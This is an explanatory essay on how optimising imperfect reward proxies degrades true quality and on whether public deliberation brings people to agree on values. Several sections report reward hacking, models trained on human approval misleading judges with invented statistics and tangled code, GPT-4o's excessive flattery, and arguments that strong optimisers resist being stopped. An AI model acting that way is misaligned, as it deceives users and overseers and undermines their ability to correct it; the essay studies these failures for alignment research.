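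If every answer is relevant (*p* = 1), 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 comparisons allow at most 5.2. Five hundred times as much data raises the maximum gain by a little over a third. Once *d*² exceeds the logarithm, optimising further cannot raise the maximum and may do damage.

In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for human judges, and much smaller reward models learned from it. The best quality the system reached grew roughly as √log *M*, as predicted, although log *M* fitted almost as well for the smallest model. The researchers have yet to test the law on human preferences. If it holds, collecting more judgements will always improve the results, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

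### Leaving out something people value

A proxy can also fail because it leaves something out, even if it is measured without error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world with limited resources where people value several attributes but the reward counts only some of them. Suppose residents value the speed and reach of their buses equally, and the budget allows any plan where speed² + reach² is at most 100, but the council rewards only speed.

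| Stage | Speed (the reward) | Reach | Speed + reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Spare money goes into speed | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| The learner cuts reach to gain speed | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| All the money goes into speed | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The reward rises at every stage. The residents gain at first but end up worse off than they began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a learner settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. This happens because, as long as any money still goes to reach, moving it to speed would earn more reward.

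They also prove that, under certain assumptions, there is no limit to how large the harm can be. The learner must keep pursuing the same reward, an attribute outside the reward must be able to fall far enough, and extreme changes in any direction must be either impossible or bad. The last condition holds, for example, if each further increase in an attribute adds less value, relative to the resources it requires, than the one before.

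In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that these assumptions are too strong because they rule out any limit to how bad things can get, though proxies can clearly fail where such a limit exists. The assumptions are also too weak to guarantee a loss in any particular case. If the town had started with a speed of 3 and a reach of 5, its total would have risen from 8 to 10, because reach cannot fall below zero.

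Neth suggests a simpler condition. Suppose some attribute outside the reward is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today. Then maximising the reward must eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. Residents of a divided town can use this condition without agreeing on a full ranking of plans, as long as they agree that a network serving almost nobody outside the centre, however fast, would be worse than the one they have. The condition does not show how soon people would become worse off, and a council that stops early may still gain.

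### Proxies that are almost right

Improving the proxy may not be enough, because even a very accurate one can contain a disastrous error. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that sets two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting makes two trains collide. If a proxy matches the first three values but gives the collision a 1, it is right in three cases out of four, but a system that maximises it will crash the trains.

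Cross and colleagues prove something similar for a world that can vary continuously. A disastrous proxy can pass any test the designers set, however strict, as long as the test allows some error. Such a proxy matches people's values almost everywhere but has a narrow spike in its score at the worst possible state. The proof shows that disastrous proxies exist but gives no estimate of how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

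Errors do less damage in another of their models, where the proxy includes everything people value but with the wrong weights. Optimisation then ends at a point where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. If people find every such point acceptable, no error in the weights can lead to an unacceptable result. In the bus example, rewarding reach as well as speed would keep the total at 10 or more even if the weights were badly wrong. But if one of these points is terrible, as when a restaurant spends its whole budget on serving as many bad meals as possible, some choice of weights will lead optimisation to that point.

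In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for completely safe proxies, meaning that no change in behaviour can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. Suppose cleaning an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen is really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, but the proxy gives one point for each. If a robot cleans the same rooms every day, this proxy is safe, because any two rooms are worth more than any one.

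The guarantee no longer holds if the robot can choose its actions at random. Cleaning only the bedroom scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1.5. Cleaning the attic every day and the bedroom on a random one day in ten scores higher on the proxy, at 1.1, but is worth only 1.15. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when a learner can choose any probabilities, a proxy is safe in this sense only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. They acknowledge that their definition is strict, since a proxy can fail it because of policies that no learner would ever adopt. For a finite list of policies, such as a shortlist of bus plans, there are safe proxies that are simpler than the true reward.

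In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much people would have to tell a very capable learner to make it safe. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe, and people want the learner to reach a safe one at least half the time. In a simple version of their model, the proxy must then contain at least 2.3/*p* bits of information about people's values, where *p* is the chance that a capable learner could bring about any particular outcome. If *p* is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. It needs so many because an outcome the designer has marked as safe may turn out to be impossible, so the designer must identify a great many alternatives.

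This argument assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Real values are more regular than that, since someone who objects to one train crash will object to the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes with the same value and argue that the requirement could stay just as high, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work. More hopefully, they also prove that even with very little information, there is generally some proxy and some moderate amount of optimisation that does better than no optimisation.

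### When people are the judges

In all these models, the designer of the study knows the true reward. With human judges, making answers look right may be easier for a learner than making them right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in ordinary training on human feedback. They trained language models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, using rewards meant to imitate human approval. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

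Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On reading questions, training with one of the rewards raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. The trained models invented more convincing statistics and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests people tried.

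These figures may not be reliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the bugs in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claim. The other experiments are now in doubt too, though neither side disputes that training on approval gives a system an incentive to mislead.

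In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it praised and agreed with users excessively. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seemed to have weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had produced good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The incident fits the theory well, but OpenAI had made several changes at once, so it is unclear how much the ratings alone contributed.

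Social media companies have optimised a proxy for people's interests for much longer. Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking system, which chose posts that users were likely to click on, share or like. It showed people more angry posts and more posts hostile to their political opponents than a feed in time order did. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts the system chose. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the anger, but it may also have shown them more posts they already agreed with. A better proxy for individual satisfaction may still be a poor proxy for what is good for public debate.

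The best recent evidence of decline comes from the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, because the researchers knew the true answers. Motwani and colleagues saw a similar decline in stories, but they measured it with an AI judge.

### Stopping early and limiting change

If quality rises and then falls, the simplest defence is to stop near the peak. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that this worked like stopping early, because true quality at any given distance from the starting policy was the same with the penalty as without it.

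Both methods require people to know roughly where the peak is. Neth points out that they need only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse, not a precise measure of quality. A town can often tell this from a trial of a bus plan, but not when the harm takes decades to appear. The method also fails if the learner prevents people from stopping it, as Byrnes fears. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that strong optimisation favours such resistance, because restrictions on a system rule out some of its highest-scoring actions.

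Cross and colleagues suggest a quantiliser, a system that picks at random from the best few per cent of its options instead of taking the best one. Suppose a council takes the sort of plans its planners normally draw up, ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top 1 per cent. No plan is then more than a hundred times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random pick from all the plans. If one ordinary plan in a million would be a disaster, the chance of picking a disaster is at most one in ten thousand, however bad the proxy is.

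To rely on a quantiliser, people must know that their ordinary options are safe, which is much easier to check than whether a proxy is right. But the limit it puts on harmful plans also applies to brilliant ones. AlphaGo's move 37 was a move that a human would choose one time in ten thousand. A quantiliser that started from human play and kept the top 1 per cent would have played it at most one time in a hundred.

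Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter limit, under which the learner must leave everything outside its reward unchanged. Any increase in the reward is then a real improvement, provided the reward correctly values the attributes it includes. In the bus example, the learner could have raised speed from 3 to 6 but would have had to stop before cutting reach. However, someone has to monitor reach, and councils often use proxies because they cannot measure everything that matters.

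### Fresh judgements and more judges

People can also go on judging new results as the learner produces them, which stopped the endless volleys in the Pong experiment. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning. If people retrain the reward model at *k* evenly spaced points, true quality becomes

quality = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*)

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and a distance of 10, quality is −1.5 with a single reward model and 5.4 with four used in succession. Gao and colleagues did not test this estimate, which assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances add up. Fresh judgements also help only if people can assess the new results, because someone who cannot spot a false statistic will approve it in every round.

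A council could change the reward itself as conditions change. For instance, after the learner had cut reach from 8 to 6, the council could start rewarding reach. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can lead to the best possible state if each new reward covers the attributes where extra resources currently do the most and the least good, and the learner leaves the other attributes unchanged. Neth replies that the council would need to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters at every stage, which would leave it little need for a proxy.

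Using several judges helps when they make different mistakes. In the earlier survey example, errors varied as much as quality, so half of any high score was luck. Averaging the scores of four judges whose errors are independent reduces that share to a fifth. But if half of each judge's error variance comes from a mistake they all share, luck still accounts for about 38 per cent with four judges and a third with a million.

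Reward models trained on the same data often share mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that combining several reward models can reduce reward hacking but does not eliminate it. The council would do better with judges who see different things, such as a driver, a wheelchair user and someone who has had to give up the bus, and it would need a way to check whether their errors differ.

### Detecting overoptimisation without an agreed measure

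Researchers could draw these curves because they had chosen a measure of true quality in advance. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out a second gap, between what people choose and what they intend. Wen and colleagues add that developers who check a few examples may be fooled in the same way as the original judges.

Some checks don't need a complete definition of quality. A council can mix in questions with known answers, compare quick verdicts with those of people who have studied the plan for a month, or track things outside the reward, such as how many people have stopped using the buses. If approval rises while results on these checks get worse, something has probably gone wrong. The checks work well for finding factual mistakes and hidden side effects, but the council cannot use them to decide how much a lost bus route should count against a faster journey.

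Suppose people in the centre of town and people on the edge judge the same learner differently. When the learner moves a distance *d* from the present timetable, quality is *d*(1 − 0.1*d*) for those in the centre and *d*(1 − 0.25*d*) for those on the edge.

| Distance *d* | Centre | Edge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
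| 6 | 2.4 | −3 | −0.3 |

Up to a distance of 2, both groups gain from further optimisation, and beyond 5 both lose. In these ranges the council can tell whether to continue without deciding whose judgement matters more, as long as people can see the effects and report them honestly. Between 2 and 5, the centre gains while the edge loses. A council that protects the worse-off group will stop at 2, one that maximises the average will stop at about 2.9, and one that follows the centre will go on to 5. The council therefore has to choose again between the average and the worst-off when it decides where to stop, even with better monitoring.

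## Would people agree if they knew more and talked longer?

The council could avoid that choice if residents stopped disagreeing once they understood the plans and heard each other out. It could ask a few hundred of them to study the plans for a month, train a reward model on their verdicts, and have the learner aim at what informed residents accept. Supporters of extrapolated volition rely on a similar kind of agreement. If the residents still disagree after a month, the learner needs a procedure such as a vote, or it must leave the choice to people, as many sceptics would prefer.

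*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that disputes about values are easier to resolve than they look. When one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another ranks it below, both have reasons, which they can debate, refine and perhaps reconcile. A preference ranking leaves those reasons out, so the dispute looks like a difference in taste. Leibo and colleagues, by contrast, expect disagreement to last however much people know. Researchers have tested parts of this dispute by bringing people together to talk.

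### A weekend in Dallas

A deliberative poll is meant to show what people would think under good conditions. Researchers survey a random sample, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and survey them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a national example, America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas, and all but three finished. They discussed 47 proposals in moderated groups of about 13 and put questions to panels of experts with opposing views. Before and after, they rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions without attending.

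The researchers focused on 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties. On 22 of them, the average Democrat and the average Republican moved closer together, while the control group hardly changed.

| Proposal | Gap between parties before | Gap after | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.8 | 2.3 | Republican support fell from 65% to 34% |
| Government savings bond for every newborn | 4.1 | 2.2 | Democratic support fell from 62% to 21% |
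| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 5.7 | 3.9 | Republican support fell from 69% to 48% |
| Tax capital gains like wages | 1.7 | 1.9 | Almost none |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.1 | 3.3 | Democrats became more opposed |
| Green New Deal | 4.6 | 5.0 | Republicans became slightly more opposed |

Republicans became more sympathetic to immigrants, and Democrats became less enthusiastic about several expensive programmes, partly because they worried about the national debt. People who had started at 0 or 10 moved towards the middle on all 26 proposals. That was the only direction they could move, but they moved significantly more than people at the extremes of the control group.

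These are large changes for one weekend, but they fall well short of agreement. Across the 26 proposals, the average gap between the parties shrank from about 3.9 points to 3.0, so roughly three quarters of it remained. On 17 proposals, the parties' averages were still on opposite sides of the midpoint. The other 21 proposals had divided the parties less sharply, and the gap narrowed significantly on only five of them.

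Fishkin and colleagues also report that some effects faded, though the participants' voting intentions still differed greatly from the control group's more than a year later. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) reports that participants returned to their old views but remained more active in civic life. They may have forgotten the arguments, or gone home to friends and news channels that supported their earlier opinions. Anyone who wanted a learner to aim at informed opinion would have to decide whether that meant what people thought at the end of the discussions or a year later.

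### Which values are wiser

People who disagree about policies may still agree about the values behind them. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested this on 500 Americans chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant considered how ChatGPT should answer one of three difficult questions. In one, a Christian girl who was considering an abortion asked what she should do. The study, which OpenAI funded, had four steps:

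1. A chatbot interviewed each person about their answer. It looked for the value behind any slogan or rule and wrote it on a "values card", which listed what the person pays attention to when making such a choice.
2. GPT-4 wrote stories in which someone stopped relying on one value and started relying on another.
3. Each participant read three stories and said whether the character had become wiser.
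4. When most readers said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second.

They call the result a moral graph. It had 85 values and 100 arrows, including one from instilling discipline in a child to igniting the child's curiosity. According to Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the researchers' own report, Republicans and Democrats often started with different values but agreed that a third was wiser than either. Of 71 possible arrows with enough votes to consider, the researchers dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction. When they showed participants where their own value was in the graph, 89 per cent thought its position was fair.

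The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. A value scores well if people judge it wiser than other values that score well. "Informed autonomy", the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion, rose to the top of this ranking as more people's judgements came in, but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. This is a small sign that people can recognise wisdom that comes from an experience they have not had.

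The near-unanimity about arrows is harder to interpret because GPT-4 was instructed to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Readers may have agreed because the stories were well told. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people.

Agreement about a value can also hide disagreement about when to apply it. One participant began by calling abortion murder. After a long interview, the chatbot produced a card saying that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant accepted this for Christians but objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would mean supporting a false religion. When the chatbot asked again, the participant answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot accepted the card, which did not mention this condition. A Muslim could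 endorse the same card and want ChatGPT to encourage Muslims to follow their faith, which this participant opposed.

The institute concedes that people will always disagree about exactly how a model should respond, and expects participants to be less satisfied once a moral graph has real consequences.

### Experts who still disagree

Professional philosophers spend years on ethics, know the main arguments on each side, and discuss them with people who disagree, but they still disagree with each other. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of 1,785 philosophers, by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 32 per cent accepted or leaned towards deontology, 31 per cent consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and 37 per cent virtue ethics, which starts from good character. These figures include people who chose more than one. The survey also found that 62 per cent leaned towards thinking there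 are objective moral truths, while 26 per cent leaned towards thinking there are none.

Philosophers agreed more about some particular cases. About 82 per cent considered abortion in the first three months permissible, and 75 per cent considered capital punishment impermissible. But they split almost evenly on eating meat, with 48 per cent accepting it and about 45 per cent favouring a vegetarian or vegan diet. The moral graph suggests that people can share general values but disagree about cases. Many philosophers agree on the verdict in a case but disagree about the theory behind it, and a learner that needs only the verdict could use that agreement.

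The survey is evidence against the idea that disputes last only because people haven't heard the arguments. It is weaker evidence that no amount of discussion would end them, because philosophers build careers on finding new objections and nobody requires them to reach a decision. Their agreement is no easier to interpret, since it may come from shared political views that have little to do with their expertise.

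### When AI companies asked the public

Two AI companies have asked the public what rules their models should follow. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project of 2023, about 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers compiled the popular ones into a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers during training. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in the constitution Anthropic had written. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias.

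This project changed a model, but it shows less about whether people agree. Its voting platform, Polis, selects the statements with the broadest support, so the most divisive ones are left out of the constitution. Klingefjord and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, complain that the remaining statements are often empty, such as "The AI should always do the right thing."

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) avoided this problem by asking people about particular answers. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read at least five requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They agreed most about honesty, fairness and objectivity,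 and least about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent measures how well people's choices matched one model's interpretation of the rules. It does not directly measure how much people agreed with each other. OpenAI adds that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which may have influenced its interpretation. The result also depends on the questions. When OpenAI later released a dataset of public judgements, it warned that ["different prompts, populations, and aggregation choices"] would give different scores.

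OpenAI looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the rules and put them through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the project, describes one adopted change, which makes clear that a model may write political persuasion for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns. Many participants also wanted the rules to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, and a large share wanted them to allow erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI adopted neither proposal, citing the danger of mass political targeting and, for erotica, the need for better safeguards. These may be sensible reasons, especially since participants had judged each answer in isolation, without weighing such risks. But OpenAI made the final decision where its views and the public's differed, and it did not ask participants whether the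 new wording reflected what they had meant.

Participants in these two projects gave their judgements without discussing them, so neither project tested whether talking would have brought them closer.

### What produces the agreement

People who converge after a discussion may have learned something, but they may also have followed a slanted briefing, taken hints from a moderator, or wanted to please the people in the room. Fishkin and colleagues took precautions against all three of these other influences. Experts with opposing views checked the briefing materials, and participants gave their final ratings in confidential questionnaires. More than 90 per cent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group.

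These precautions make crude pressure unlikely, but subtler influences remain possible. An accurate briefing can still give one consideration more prominence than another, and people may not notice a moderator's influence. Participants also warmed to the other party, Democrats by 13 points and Republicans by 14 on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who has spent three days with a likeable opponent may soften their answers out of goodwill, even in private.

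In earlier deliberative polls that separated the effects of information and discussion, information alone changed opinions little or not at all. Reading other people's opinions did not increase agreement in the Habermas Machine experiments. Discussion therefore seems to matter, but it could work by making people take unfamiliar arguments seriously or by making them want to get along.

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying one factor at a time. Researchers would write two briefings with the same facts but a different order and emphasis, and have people on each side approve both. They would randomly assign each participant to one briefing and one setting: alone, in a group with a human moderator, or in a group with an automated moderator. Participants would privately rate general aims and particular plans at the end and again a year later.

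| If agreement comes mainly from | The researchers should find that |
|---|---|
| Better understanding | Both briefings lead to similar views, which last and are strongest among people who learned most |
| The briefing's emphasis | People who read different briefings end up with different views |
| The moderator | Views differ between groups with different moderators |
| Social pressure | Each group agrees internally, but groups end up far apart, and views drift back afterwards |
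| Vague wording | People agree about aims but not about plans |

Suppose one briefing on the bus plans opens with the jobs that people on the edge of town could lose, and the other opens with the hours that the centre would save. If 70 per cent of residents choose plan Y after reading the first and 70 per cent choose plan X after reading the second, there is no single informed opinion for a learner to aim at, and whoever writes the briefing in effect chooses the reward. If most residents chose the same plan after either briefing, and still preferred it a year later, the council would have a much better reason to train a learner on their verdicts.

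Two briefings and three ways of considering them make six combinations. With about 500 people in each, as in Dallas, the experiment would need about 3,000 participants. Fishkin and colleagues point out that online video discussions avoid the travel and hotel costs of meeting in person, and that an automated moderator can already run many small groups at once.
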